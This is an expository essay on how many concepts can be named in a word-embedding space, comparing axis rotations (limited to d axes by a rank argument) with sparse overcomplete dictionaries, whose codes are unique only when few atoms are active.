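# How many concepts can be named in a vector space: rotations limited by dimension, and sparse overcomplete codes

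## What it means to name the axes of a word-vector space

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from which words tend to occur near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If the list has d numbers, each word is a point in a d-dimensional space, and each position in the list corresponds to one coordinate axis. Naming an axis means finding a concept shared by the words that score highest on it. If the top words on axis 17 were "trout", "salmon" and "herring", a reader could name the axis "fish".

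Nobody can name most axes of most word vectors. Researchers have tried rotating the axes until they line up with recognisable concepts, and replacing the d axes with a longer list of directions, of which each word uses only some. The two methods differ in how many concepts they can name at once.

### Where the numbers come from

Skip-gram, one of the two standard methods, runs through a text word by word and adjusts the vectors until each word predicts its neighbours well. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, write the probability of finding word c near word w as

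p(c | w) = exp(v′(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(v′(k) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. Each word has two vectors here, v for its role as the centre word and v′ for its role as a neighbour. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The full sum is too expensive for a vocabulary of any size, so in practice the program learns to tell real neighbours from a few randomly drawn words, again by dot products. Once training ends, as Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, explains, the neighbour vectors go in the bin and v(w) is the word vector.

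GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other standard method, starts with a table of how often each word j occurs near each word i. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of the vectors for i and j, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of that count. In both methods, the user chooses d. Most of the models that Pennington and colleagues compare have 300 dimensions, and 300 became the usual size.

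The resulting spaces capture much about meaning. On the Stanford NLP Group's GloVe project page, the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "frogs" and "toad", followed by "litoria" and "leptodactylidae", a genus and a family of frogs. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris". Newer language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, whereas skip-gram and GloVe give "bank" the same vector for rivers and for money. The older kind is still in use. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes newly trained sets in 50 to 300 dimensions and lists work on interpretability among the reasons to keep using such vectors.

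### Why the raw axes have no names

None of these successes depends on the individual coordinates. Frog and toad are neighbours because the angle between their vectors is small. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle, which is the dot product divided by the two lengths. Now turn the whole space about its origin. In matrix form an orthogonal rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and so for any two vectors u and v

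(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u · v.

Applying the same rotation Q to all the word vectors and neighbour vectors preserves every dot product, and therefore every length and cosine. Every skip-gram probability and GloVe error also stays the same, so the training text gives no reason to prefer one orientation over another. In 300 dimensions, this leaves 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 independent rotation angles undetermined.

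Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that word vectors fit the text equally well after any invertible change of coordinates, including stretching and shearing, if the neighbour vectors undergo the compensating inverse change. Only orthogonal changes (rotations and reflections), with or without uniform rescaling, preserve all the cosines between words.

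Training the same model twice shows that its axes are arbitrary. Each run starts from random numbers, and Rettenmeier describes the orientation of the finished space as random too. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with identical settings, using fastText, a relative of skip-gram that also uses fragments of words. He then looked for matching axes across the two models by comparing the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The raw axes matched poorly. The leading axes matched much better after he rotated each model to its own principal axes, the directions along which its words spread out most. The two spaces had nearly the same shape in different orientations, so a name given to raw axis 17 in one training run would be useless in the next.

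The raw axes bear this out. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, drew axes at random from a 300-dimensional skip-gram model and printed the top five words for each. One axis gave "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled". Another gave "score, two, best, three, four", which is mostly about numbers, and they judge that only a few of the 300 can be read even that well. Those few are consistent with the axes being arbitrary, because a randomly placed axis will sometimes fall near a recognisable direction. The axes can also have some influence on the path training takes, even when the objective does not depend on them. GloVe's optimiser, AdaGrad, for example, sets its step size separately for each coordinate.

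### A turn of 45 degrees

Two dimensions are enough to see how a perfectly orderly code can look like a muddle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use such a case, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Suppose that one axis measures how much a word has to do with countries and the other how much it has to do with public office. Three invented words have the coordinates on the left of the table. Then someone turns the plane by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

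x = (country − office) / √2 and y = (country + office) / √2.

| Word | Country | Office | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| france | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| minister | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| ambassador | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 2.12 |

Before the rotation, "france" has a value of zero on the office axis, and "minister" has a value of zero on the country axis. Afterwards, both words have sizeable values on both axes. Anyone who sorts the vocabulary by y will find ambassadors, countries and ministers listed together, and will probably conclude that y has no particular meaning.

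The rotation loses no information. The dot product of "france" and "ambassador" was 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and it is still 1.41 × (−0.71) + 1.41 × 2.12 = 2. The formulas country = (x + y) / √2 and office = (y − x) / √2 recover the left half of the table exactly. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) contrast rotation with projection, which loses information when it flattens a space into a two-dimensional picture.

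So a coordinate that responds to several concepts is not evidence that the concepts share a direction. In this example, the concepts' directions stay at right angles to each other, and only the axes used to measure them have moved. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish this case from superposition, in which the feature directions themselves overlap.

### The first remedy: turn the axes

If the axes point the wrong way, the obvious fix is to rotate them. The right rotation is known in the toy example, but in a real space a program has to search for it using some criterion.

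Park and colleagues borrow their criterion from psychology, where questionnaire designers have had the same problem for decades. In one of their examples, six questions about engineering are meant to measure two traits, problem-solving and interest. Factor analysis first places a problem-solving question at (0.759, −0.389) and an interest question at (0.630, 0.521), which is hard to interpret. After rotation they are at (0.830, 0.153) and (0.194, 0.793), and each question clearly belongs to one trait. The criterion favors tables in which each row, or each column, has a few large numbers and many small ones. In its simplest form, it multiplies the squares of every pair of a word's coordinates and adds up the products for all the words; a smaller total is better. For the three words above, the total is 4 on the concept axes and 10.25 on the turned ones, so a search that starts from x and y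 will turn back towards country and office. It will stop about 11 degrees short because "ambassador" belongs to both concepts and pulls the solution towards it. The search finds the axes with the smallest total for the given words, which may not be exactly the ones a person had in mind.

An orthogonal rotation keeps the new axes at right angles to each other. An oblique rotation, which is not strictly a rotation, lets them meet at other angles, which suits concepts that tend to occur together. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the agreement between skip-gram cosines and human judgements of word similarity was 0.374 both before rotation and after each of four orthogonal rotations, which necessarily preserve cosines. Oblique rotations can change cosines, and in this case they raised the agreement to between 0.417 and 0.422.

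On real word vectors, orthogonal rotation produced axes with top words such as "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". Neither kind of rotation changes the number of dimensions, so a vector of 300 numbers still has 300 after rotation.

### The second remedy: lengthen the list

Suppose that a third concept, diplomacy, matters in the toy plane, and that its direction is one part country to two parts office. An oblique rotation can give diplomacy an axis, but a plane has only two axes, so diplomacy must replace country or office. If it replaces office, "ambassador" becomes (0, 2.24), which uses only the diplomacy axis, but "minister" becomes (−1, 2.24), a combination of diplomacy and negative country.

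The second remedy is to use more directions than the space has dimensions. A dictionary is a set of M directions used to rebuild vectors, and each direction is called an atom. The dictionary is overcomplete if M is greater than d, the number of dimensions. A sparse code describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few atoms and gives all the others a weight of zero.

Take four atoms of length 1 in the plane: country, office, diplomacy and, for good measure, sport. Here is "ambassador" under both remedies.

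| Description of "ambassador" | Entries |
|---|---|
| Raw vector | −0.71, 2.12 |
| Rotated, two axes | country 1, office 2 |
| Sparse code, four atoms | country 0, office 0, diplomacy 2.24, sport 0 |

The two lower rows describe the same point. With two axes, each vector had only one exact description, but an overcomplete dictionary always allows infinitely many, including both 1 × country + 2 × office and 2.24 × diplomacy for this point. The method therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, and it prefers a small total weight. Under this rule 2.24 × diplomacy is better than 1 × country + 2 × office, whose weights total 3.

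Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied this idea to ready-made word vectors. Write x for a word's vector, D for the table whose M columns are the atoms, and a for the word's list of M weights. Their program looks for the D and the weights that minimise, summed over all words,

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

plus a small penalty that stops the atoms from growing without limit. The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, and the number λ sets how heavily they count. A larger λ makes more weights exactly zero and the rebuilt vector less accurate. Here the two remedies part company in another respect. A rotation can always be undone, whereas Da is in general only close to x.

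Faruqui and colleagues turned vectors of 300 numbers into sparse vectors of 3,000, of which 91 per cent were zero for GloVe and 92 per cent for skip-gram. A typical GloVe word still had about 270 active atoms (9 per cent of 3,000), only slightly fewer than the 300 numbers it began with. A smaller set of vectors, which went from 50 entries to 500 with 98 per cent zeros, had only about 10 active atoms per word.

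### The question, and the letters

Three letters will do for everything that follows. The dimension of the space is d. The number of concepts to be named, or of atoms in a dictionary, is M. The number of atoms active on one input, here one word, is s. For the GloVe vectors just described, d is 300, M is 3,000 and s is about 270. (The literature is not uniform. Faruqui and colleagues write L and K for d and M, and Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features, which is confusing for anyone who reads both.)

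The question is then how many concepts each remedy can label at the same time, with one axis or one atom for each concept.

A rotation can point an axis in any direction, so if we could rotate the axes again for each question, there would be effectively no limit on how many concepts we could name. With one fixed rotation, we can name at most d concepts at the same time, because a d-dimensional space has at most d independent directions.

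Counting one name for each axis is the stricter choice, because an axis has two ends. In the word lists that Zobnin prints, the highest-scoring words often share one theme and the lowest-scoring words an unrelated one. Counting both themes as names would at most double the limit, to 2d. The stricter count also fits the toy example, in which zero on the country axis means that a word has nothing to do with countries and a large value means that it has a lot to do with them.

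A dictionary has M labels, one for each atom. M can be as large as we like, since adding an atom only adds a column to a table, so M alone is not very informative. In the toy plane, the country atom has weight 0 in the sparse code for "ambassador", but its dot product with the vector is 1 because the country and diplomacy atoms overlap. Reading the concept from the dot product therefore gives a different answer from reading it from the weight. Whether the M labels are useful depends on whether the right weights can be computed from the d numbers in the vector, and that depends on s, the number of atoms active together.

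## Why a rotation yields at most as many axes as there are dimensions

Changing the axes of a d-dimensional space replaces d axes with d others. If the new axes are the columns of a matrix R, the new coordinates c of a word vector x must satisfy x = Rc. With fewer than d columns, some vectors would have no coordinates. With more than d, at least one column would be a linear combination of the others, so any vector that had one list of coordinates would have infinitely many. R must therefore have exactly d columns for every vector to have exactly one list. The argument doesn't depend on the angles between the axes, so it applies to oblique rotations as well as orthogonal ones.

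The limit of d concepts applies even without a rotation matrix. Suppose we write M separate formulas, each of which takes the d numbers of a word vector and returns the value of one concept. If the formulas are linear and exact, and the concepts can vary freely, M cannot exceed d.

### The rank proof

The proof is short in the setup used by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is about dogs", and z lists the values of M features on one input. The vector x stores these values as a weighted sum of directions, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M. This can be written as x = Az, where A has d rows and the M directions as its columns. A linear readout estimates feature i with one fixed dot product, bᵢ · x. If the readout directions bᵢ are the columns of B, the M estimates together are BᵀAz.

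The entry of BᵀA in row i and column j is bᵢ · aⱼ, the response of readout i to feature j. When i and j differ, this number is interference, a false signal from one feature in the readout of another. Exact readout without interference means that BᵀAz = z for every z, and so

BᵀA = I,

where I is the M-by-M identity matrix.

The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs fill. The identity returns every list of M numbers unchanged, so its rank is M. The product BᵀA maps M numbers to d numbers, then maps those d numbers back to M. The second map is linear and cannot add dimensions, so the rank of the product is at most d. The two ranks must be equal, so M ≤ d.

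Suppose we add a third concept, diplomacy, to the toy plane of country and office, with the unit direction (0.45, 0.89). An exact readout for country has to ignore office, so it must lie along the country axis. But then it responds to diplomacy 0.45 times as strongly as to country, so no readout in the plane can detect country while ignoring both office and diplomacy.

Two concepts don't cause this problem, even when their directions are far from perpendicular. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy" directions that are less than 90° apart. The readout for "cat" only has to be at right angles to the "happy" direction, and the readout for "happy" to the "cat" direction. If we drop office from the toy plane and keep country and diplomacy, the readouts (1, −0.5) and (0, 1.12) recover both values exactly. For "ambassador", they return its oblique coordinates from the earlier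 example. An oblique rotation is the exact readout of d features whose directions are not at right angles.

The limit requires only that each feature sometimes occurs alone. If feature j has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the estimates are column j of BᵀA, which must equal column j of the identity matrix for the readout to be exact. So the limit holds even if no input has more than one active feature, and making features rarer does not raise it as long as the readout must be linear and exact.

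The limit relaxes when some features are determined by others. For example, three concepts can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with every word belonging to exactly one concept and placed at that concept's vector. A word's dot product is 1 with its own concept's vector and −½ with the other two. Multiplying by ⅔ and adding ⅓ turns these into 1 and 0, so two numbers give an exact readout of three concepts. This works because the third concept's value is always 1 minus the sum of the other two. If a word could belong to none of the three, no point in the plane could represent it, because all three dot products would have to be −½ and they always add up to zero.

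The limit depends just as much on the readouts being exact. A matrix that is only close to the identity can have a much lower rank, so the number of readouts can exceed d if small errors are allowed.

### Zobnin's fixed total

Rotations can still differ in how many of their d axes correspond to a concept we can name. Zobnin asked which orthogonal rotation makes the axes most interpretable, and found that under his measure, the axes' total interpretability is the same for every such rotation.

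He scales all word vectors to length 1. Write wᵢ for the vector of word i and wᵢₖ for its coordinate on axis k. The score of axis k is

Iₖ = Σ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. A pair adds to the score if the two words are similar overall and also lie at the same end of this axis. To get the total, add the scores of all d axes. For any one pair, the products wᵢₖ wⱼₖ summed over k are just the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, which gives

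I₁ + I₂ + … + I_d = Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The right-hand side contains only dot products between words, which an orthogonal rotation preserves. The total across all axes is therefore fixed, so any increase on one axis requires an equal combined decrease on the others.

The rotation that concentrates the total most comes from the matrix S = WᵀW, where W has one row for each word. An axis pointing along a unit vector q scores qᵀS²q. Write q as a combination of the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S only stretches, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the amounts of stretch. If the weights in the combination are c₁, c₂ and so on, the score is

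c₁²λ₁² + c₂²λ₂² + … + c_d²λ_d².

The squared weights add up to 1, so this is an average of the λ², and it is largest when q is the first eigenvector. The best axis at right angles to that one is the second eigenvector, and so on down the list. These are the principal axes, the same ones that made Zobnin's two training runs comparable. (He prints the score of an axis as (qᵀSq)², which agrees with qᵀS²q only when q is an eigenvector, but the conclusion holds either way.)

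The three invented words "france", "minister" and "ambassador", scaled to length 1, give scores that are easy to check by hand.

| Pair of axes | First axis | Second axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, office | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Turned by 45 degrees (x, y) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Principal axes | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The top principal axis points exactly along "ambassador", which makes it partly a diplomacy axis, and the other contrasts country with office. So the rotation with the most concentrated score does not recover the two concepts that generated the example. The muddled axis y even scores higher than the clean office axis. Zobnin's measure gives an axis a high score when many similar words lie at the same end, which is only loosely related to whether a person could name the axis.

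So I would not take the result as proof that rotations cannot make more axes nameable. The criterion that Park and colleagues borrowed from factor analysis does change under rotation, and on these same words it gives country and office a better score than x and y. Even Zobnin's interpretability plots use only the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The identity does not apply to scores computed that way, because rotating the axes changes which words are included.

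Among the leading concentrated axes in his Russian models, he found ones for prepositions and conjunctions, foreign words sorted by language, surnames, grammatical cases, and the vocabulary of Wikipedia discussion pages. One could name most of these, though several describe the source text more than the meaning of words. Further down the list, the λ values are nearly equal. Rotating those lower axes among themselves hardly changes any score, so the measure can't clearly distinguish one choice of axes from another.

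### Two names for one axis

Naming both ends of each axis doubles the maximum number of named concepts from d to 2d. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues chose concepts in advance from Roget's Thesaurus and trained the vectors so that each axis lined up with one of them. This method trains new vectors instead of rotating existing ones, but the same limit on the number of axes applies. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they matched 300 concept groups to 300 dimensions and left the negative directions unused. In *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (2022), Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues used the negative directions too. Their method, BiImp, adds a term to the training objective that pushes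 the words listed under one concept towards high values on an axis and the words listed under another towards low values. The two concepts may be opposites, such as good and bad, or unrelated. In their tests, unrelated pairs did better than opposites on both interpretability and language tasks.

The rank proof shows a drawback of this doubling. If the positive end means "fish" and the negative end means "law", a word that is equally about fish and law lands at zero, where a word about neither would also be. The two concepts can therefore share an axis only if they rarely occur together. Reading them separately also takes a non-linear step, which keeps the positive part of the coordinate for one label and the negative part for the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether the words at the two ends of real axes form coherent groups.

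### Many cases from few labels

A rotation of a d-dimensional space yields at most d axes, though d yes-or-no axes can distinguish 2^d cases. For d = 300, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, which makes a limit of 300 axes seem surprisingly low.

The large number is a count of combinations. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two ideas that people often confuse under that name, using the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's example of neurons that respond to coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. A code with one neuron for each coloured shape needs 16 neurons. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs eight, and represents "red square" by two neurons firing together. Olah calls this composition. A person who knows the labels of the eight neurons can understand all 16 objects.

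Four neurons could also label up to 16 coloured shapes, because four on-or-off values have 2⁴ = 16 patterns and each shape can have its own. Olah treats this as the extreme case of superposition. But suppose 0110 stands for a red square and 1001 for a blue circle. Showing both at once switches on all four neurons, and 1111 is already the pattern for something else. Detecting the red square also requires checking that all four neurons match, which takes a threshold on top of a weighted sum. Even with a threshold, there are many groups of patterns that a single weighted sum can't separate from the rest. With two neurons, for example, it can't pick out 01 and 10 while rejecting 00 and 11.

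Olah uses a counting argument to explain why composition and superposition compete. If n yes-or-no features can occur in every combination, they have 2ⁿ states, but m on-or-off neurons have only 2^m, so n cannot exceed m. This resembles the rank limit, but the rank proof allows real numbers of unlimited precision and requires a linear readout, whereas the counting argument allows any readout and requires each neuron to have only two values. If features never occur together, each of the 2^m patterns can represent a different one, though retrieving them requires a non-linearity. Olah mentions rotation as a third, trivial sense in which a representation can be distributed, and sets it aside because it leaves the geometry unchanged.

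### A fresh rotation for each concept

A more practical way around the limit is to use a separate rotation for each concept. Given a list of words that people have marked as positive or negative, one can look for the rotation that puts sentiment on the first axis. For another concept, one starts again from the original vectors.

*Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) presents Densifier, a method that searches for an orthogonal matrix Q that places words with different labels far apart on a chosen coordinate and words with the same label close together. Each step makes a small change to Q that improves this objective. The change generally leaves Q slightly off orthogonal, so the program then replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. When the labels mark sentiment, the chosen coordinate gives every word in the vocabulary a sentiment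 score, including unlabeled words.

On a 2015 benchmark of 1,315 words and phrases, the scores agreed with human ratings at τ = 0.654, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The winner of the original competition had reached 0.626. Densifier reached 0.627 with only 77 marked words. A single axis was enough for this task, since allowing more coordinates for sentiment made almost no difference. By contrast, when Rothe and colleagues kept only some of the raw coordinates, performance began to fall once fewer than 200 remained, as expected if sentiment is spread over all the arbitrary axes.

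Rothe and colleagues also tested concreteness and word frequency. Concreteness did about as well as sentiment (0.623 against 0.622 on English news vectors), but frequency reached only 0.361. A rotation can only rearrange what is already in the vectors, and they suggest that training on context stores little about how common a word is, because rare and common words can occur in the same contexts.

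Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, replaced the step-by-step search with a formula. Their method, DensRay, squares the distances in the objective. For each pair of marked words, it computes the difference δ of their vectors and forms the d-by-d matrix δδᵀ. The matrix C is the weighted sum of these matrices over pairs with different labels, minus the weighted sum over pairs with the same label. The best direction is the unit vector q that maximises qᵀCq, which is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. On eight tests in five languages, DensRay averaged τ = 0.581 and Densifier 0.580. DensRay was more stable, since Densifier sometimes failed badly on a particular sample of marked words.

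The baseline in that paper, a linear support vector machine, averaged 0.618 and beat both rotations. This standard classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, and it finds one direction, the one perpendicular to that boundary. Dufter and Schütze point out that anyone who wants a full rotation can fill in the other d − 1 axes at random. Fitting a rotation to one concept therefore amounts to finding one direction, and the remaining axes don't have to be named.

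Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, used Densifier to fit four properties into one rotation of a 300-dimensional space. Sentiment, concreteness and frequency took one axis each, and part of speech took eight, because noun, verb, adjective and adverb do not lie on a single scale. Together they used 11 of the 300 dimensions. One can look for a word's antonym by flipping its sentiment coordinate and keeping the rest. Distances measured with and without that coordinate also helped a classifier tell antonyms from synonyms, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82, against 0.66 for earlier work.

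Rothe and Schütze assume that their four properties are uncorrelated, so that each can have axes at right angles to the others', and they warn that this may not hold for other properties. DensRay must be applied repeatedly to put several concepts into one rotation. If each new axis has to be at right angles to the earlier ones, every concept uses at least one dimension, so a d-dimensional space has room for at most d concepts. Nobody in this line of work came near that limit, and Şenel and colleagues remark that such rotations have only been demonstrated in low-dimensional subspaces.

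### Readable directions off the axes

One can also keep the original axes and read concepts from any direction in the space. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) does this with 1,468 pairs of antonyms in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction that runs from "cold" to "hot". Each word then gets 1,468 scores, one for each pair. Since many sets of scores would rebuild the same word vector, the method takes the set with the smallest sum of squares.

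The highest scores generally matched people's judgements. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten antonym pairs, five with high scores and five drawn at random from the lower-scoring half, and chose the five that best described the word. The pair they favoured most was one of the high-scoring five in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement with the scores was weaker for lower-ranked pairs, on which the annotators also disagreed with each other.

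This is nearly five labels per dimension, and each is a linear readout. This is consistent with the rank proof because the readouts interfere with one another. All 1,468 scores are weighted sums of the same 300 numbers, so 300 suitable scores determine the other 1,168. Changing a word's "hot–cold" score always changes at least one of its other 1,467 scores.

When Mathew and colleagues used a subset of about 300 antonym pairs, about as many as there were dimensions, the results became unreliable, and they left that region out of their plots. With as many directions as dimensions, each word has only one possible list of scores, and if some of the directions nearly coincide, that list can contain very large numbers that cancel. For example, if two directions in a plane are one degree apart, writing a vector of length 1 at right angles to the first requires weights of about −57 and 57. So a space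 of d dimensions allows at most d exact labels, and a set of d concepts chosen for their meaning may be a poor basis in practice.

### Does the limit still matter?

The limit may seem to rule out very little, given all these exceptions. We can have 600 names for 300 axes, astronomically many combinations, a new rotation for every concept we want to mark, and 1,468 readable antonym pairs.

I think the limit holds, but only for labels assigned one per axis, in one basis, all at the same time, with each free to vary without changing the rest. Using both ends of an axis doubles the number of labels, but the two concepts that share an axis can't be shown together. Combinations add no labels. A separate rotation for each concept works well for a task such as building a sentiment lexicon, where the limit is irrelevant. But if someone fits 1,000 rotations to get the values of 1,000 concepts for the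 same word, only the first axis of each rotation has a name. In a space of 300 dimensions, those 1,000 axes form an overcomplete dictionary, not a rotation, and if every concept is read by a dot product, the readouts must interfere.

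## How many concepts a sparse overcomplete code can hold, and what it costs

The 1,468 antonym directions of Mathew and colleagues showed that a 300-dimensional space can hold far more than 300 readable directions, and that their readouts interfere. The space has room for many more directions. The tighter limit is on s, the number of atoms active at the same time, and how large s can be depends on how one reads the code.

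### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A d-dimensional space has at most d directions at exact right angles. If the angles may be a little off 90 degrees, the number can grow exponentially with d. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which picks the directions by tossing coins. Each of the d entries of a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal chance, so every direction has length 1. The dot product of two different directions is a sum of d random signs divided by d, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, the chance that its size exceeds some tolerance μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than

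M² exp(−dμ²/2).

If this number is below 1, some sequence of tosses must produce M directions, no two of which overlap by more than μ. The number stays below 1 for any M up to exp(dμ²/4).

With μ = 0.3, which allows angles between about 72.5 and 107.5 degrees, the formula gives about 850 directions in 300 dimensions, 730,000 in 600 and 5 × 10¹¹ in 1,200. Doubling the dimension squares the number. A smaller μ makes the growth much slower because the exponent contains μ². With μ = 0.1 in 300 dimensions, the formula guarantees only two directions, although 300 perpendicular ones exist.

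### The overlap that nobody can avoid

If there are more than d directions in d dimensions, some of them must overlap. The dot products of M unit-length directions form an M-by-M table whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to M. At most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and that sum is smallest, at M²/d, when d eigenvalues each equal M/d. Subtracting M for the diagonal leaves a total of at least M(M − d)/d for the squared overlaps between different directions.

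There are M(M − 1) such entries, and the largest cannot be smaller than the average. The largest overlap in a dictionary, ignoring signs, is its coherence, μ. So

μ ≥ √[(M − d) / (d(M − 1))],

which is the Welch bound. For d = 300 and M = 3,000, the size of the GloVe dictionary of Faruqui and colleagues, it comes to √(2,700 / 899,700), or about 0.055. At least one pair of atoms must be tilted 3 degrees or more away from a right angle.

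Three degrees is a small angle, and adding atoms barely raises the bound. It is 0.058 for a million atoms in 300 dimensions, and it never exceeds 1/√d. But a dictionary reaches the bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, which is possible only for some combinations of d and M. Random directions in 300 dimensions also typically overlap by about 0.058, but 3,000 of them make 4.5 million pairs, and the worst pair usually overlaps by about 0.3.

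The small overlaps also add up. For 3,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, an atom's squared overlaps with all the others total at least 9 on average, compared with 1 for its squared overlap with itself. Whether this does harm depends on how many of the other atoms are active.

### Three directions in a plane

Well-separated directions do not guarantee that anyone can recover what was stored along them. The earlier example of words that belong to exactly one of three concepts used three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Each pair has a dot product of −½, or an overlap of ½ in absolute value. This equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller largest overlap.

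Shi and colleagues read this code with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the features cannot be negative, and one has the value t while the other two are zero. The three dot products are then t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU returns t, 0 and 0. This readout is exact for every t, including zero, so unlike the earlier linear readout, it does not require every word to belong to one of the concepts.

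If all three features have the value t, the three vectors cancel and the sum is the origin. A word with no active feature also lies there, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. If two features are active at the value 1, the sum is the negative of the third vector. The ReLU readout returns ½, ½ and 0, so it finds the right features but halves their values. A better decoder could correct the halving if features are never negative. If they can be negative, the same point could also represent the third feature with the value −1.

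Every pair of these directions is as far apart as it can be, but the three together cancel, which cannot be detected from pairwise overlaps alone.

### Two features on one line

An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows how much the reader matters. Two features share a single number h. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and

h = (feature 1) − (feature 2).

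This is the earlier trick of putting "fish" at one end of an axis and "law" at the other. A ReLU decoder estimates feature 1 as the positive part of h and feature 2 as the positive part of −h. It is correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case h is zero and the decoder misses both.

The usual score for such a readout is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the average. Here each feature's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which gives 0.99 for features active 1 per cent of the time and 0.89 for features active 10 per cent of the time. The score approaches 1 as the features become rarer, even though two features share one dimension.

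A linear decoder does no better when the features are rarer. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of either one has an R² of exactly ½ for every p. The two decoders perform equally well at p = ⅓, and the linear one is better for more frequent features.

The alternative to sharing is to give the whole line to feature 1 and drop feature 2. If the decoder always guesses zero for the dropped feature, the total squared error is p, against 2p² for sharing with a ReLU, so sharing is better for p below ½. Shi and colleagues point out that guessing the average is better than guessing zero. This lowers the error of the unshared line to p(1 − p), so sharing is then better only for p below ⅓. The best linear decoder of the shared line also has a total error of p(1 − p), so with a linear readout, sharing the line gives the same error as dropping a feature and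 guessing its average.

### When a vector has only one sparse code

These cases are small enough to check by hand, but for 3,000 atoms we need a general condition under which a d-dimensional vector x determines its sparse code a. We assume below that the dictionary D is known, that x = Da holds exactly, and that at most s entries of a are non-zero.

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight. Rank, the largest number of independent atoms, is much easier to compute. The three vectors at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent and all three sum to zero.

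If a vector has a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms, every other code for it uses more atoms. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof. Suppose a and b are different codes for the same vector, so D(a − b) = 0. The atoms at the non-zero entries of a − b are then linearly dependent, so the number of these entries is at least the spark. But a − b has at most as many non-zero entries as a and b combined, so if a has fewer than spark/2, b must have more than spark/2.

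In the toy plane of country, office, diplomacy and sport, any two atoms are independent and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and uniqueness holds only for s = 1. The only one-atom code for "ambassador" is therefore 2.24 × diplomacy. If the word was built from one part country and two parts office instead, we could not tell from its two coordinates.

Any 301 vectors in a 300-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark of a 300-dimensional overcomplete dictionary is at most 301, and codes can be guaranteed unique only up to 150 active atoms. Uniqueness must fail somewhere above that limit because 301 dependent atoms have a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving 150 of the terms to the other side of that equation gives a vector with two different codes, one on at most 151 atoms and the other on at most 150. A rotation has no such limit, since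 its code is unique even when all 300 coordinates are non-zero. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore name more concepts than a rotation, but its codes are guaranteed unique only if the number of concepts active at once is at most half the number of dimensions.

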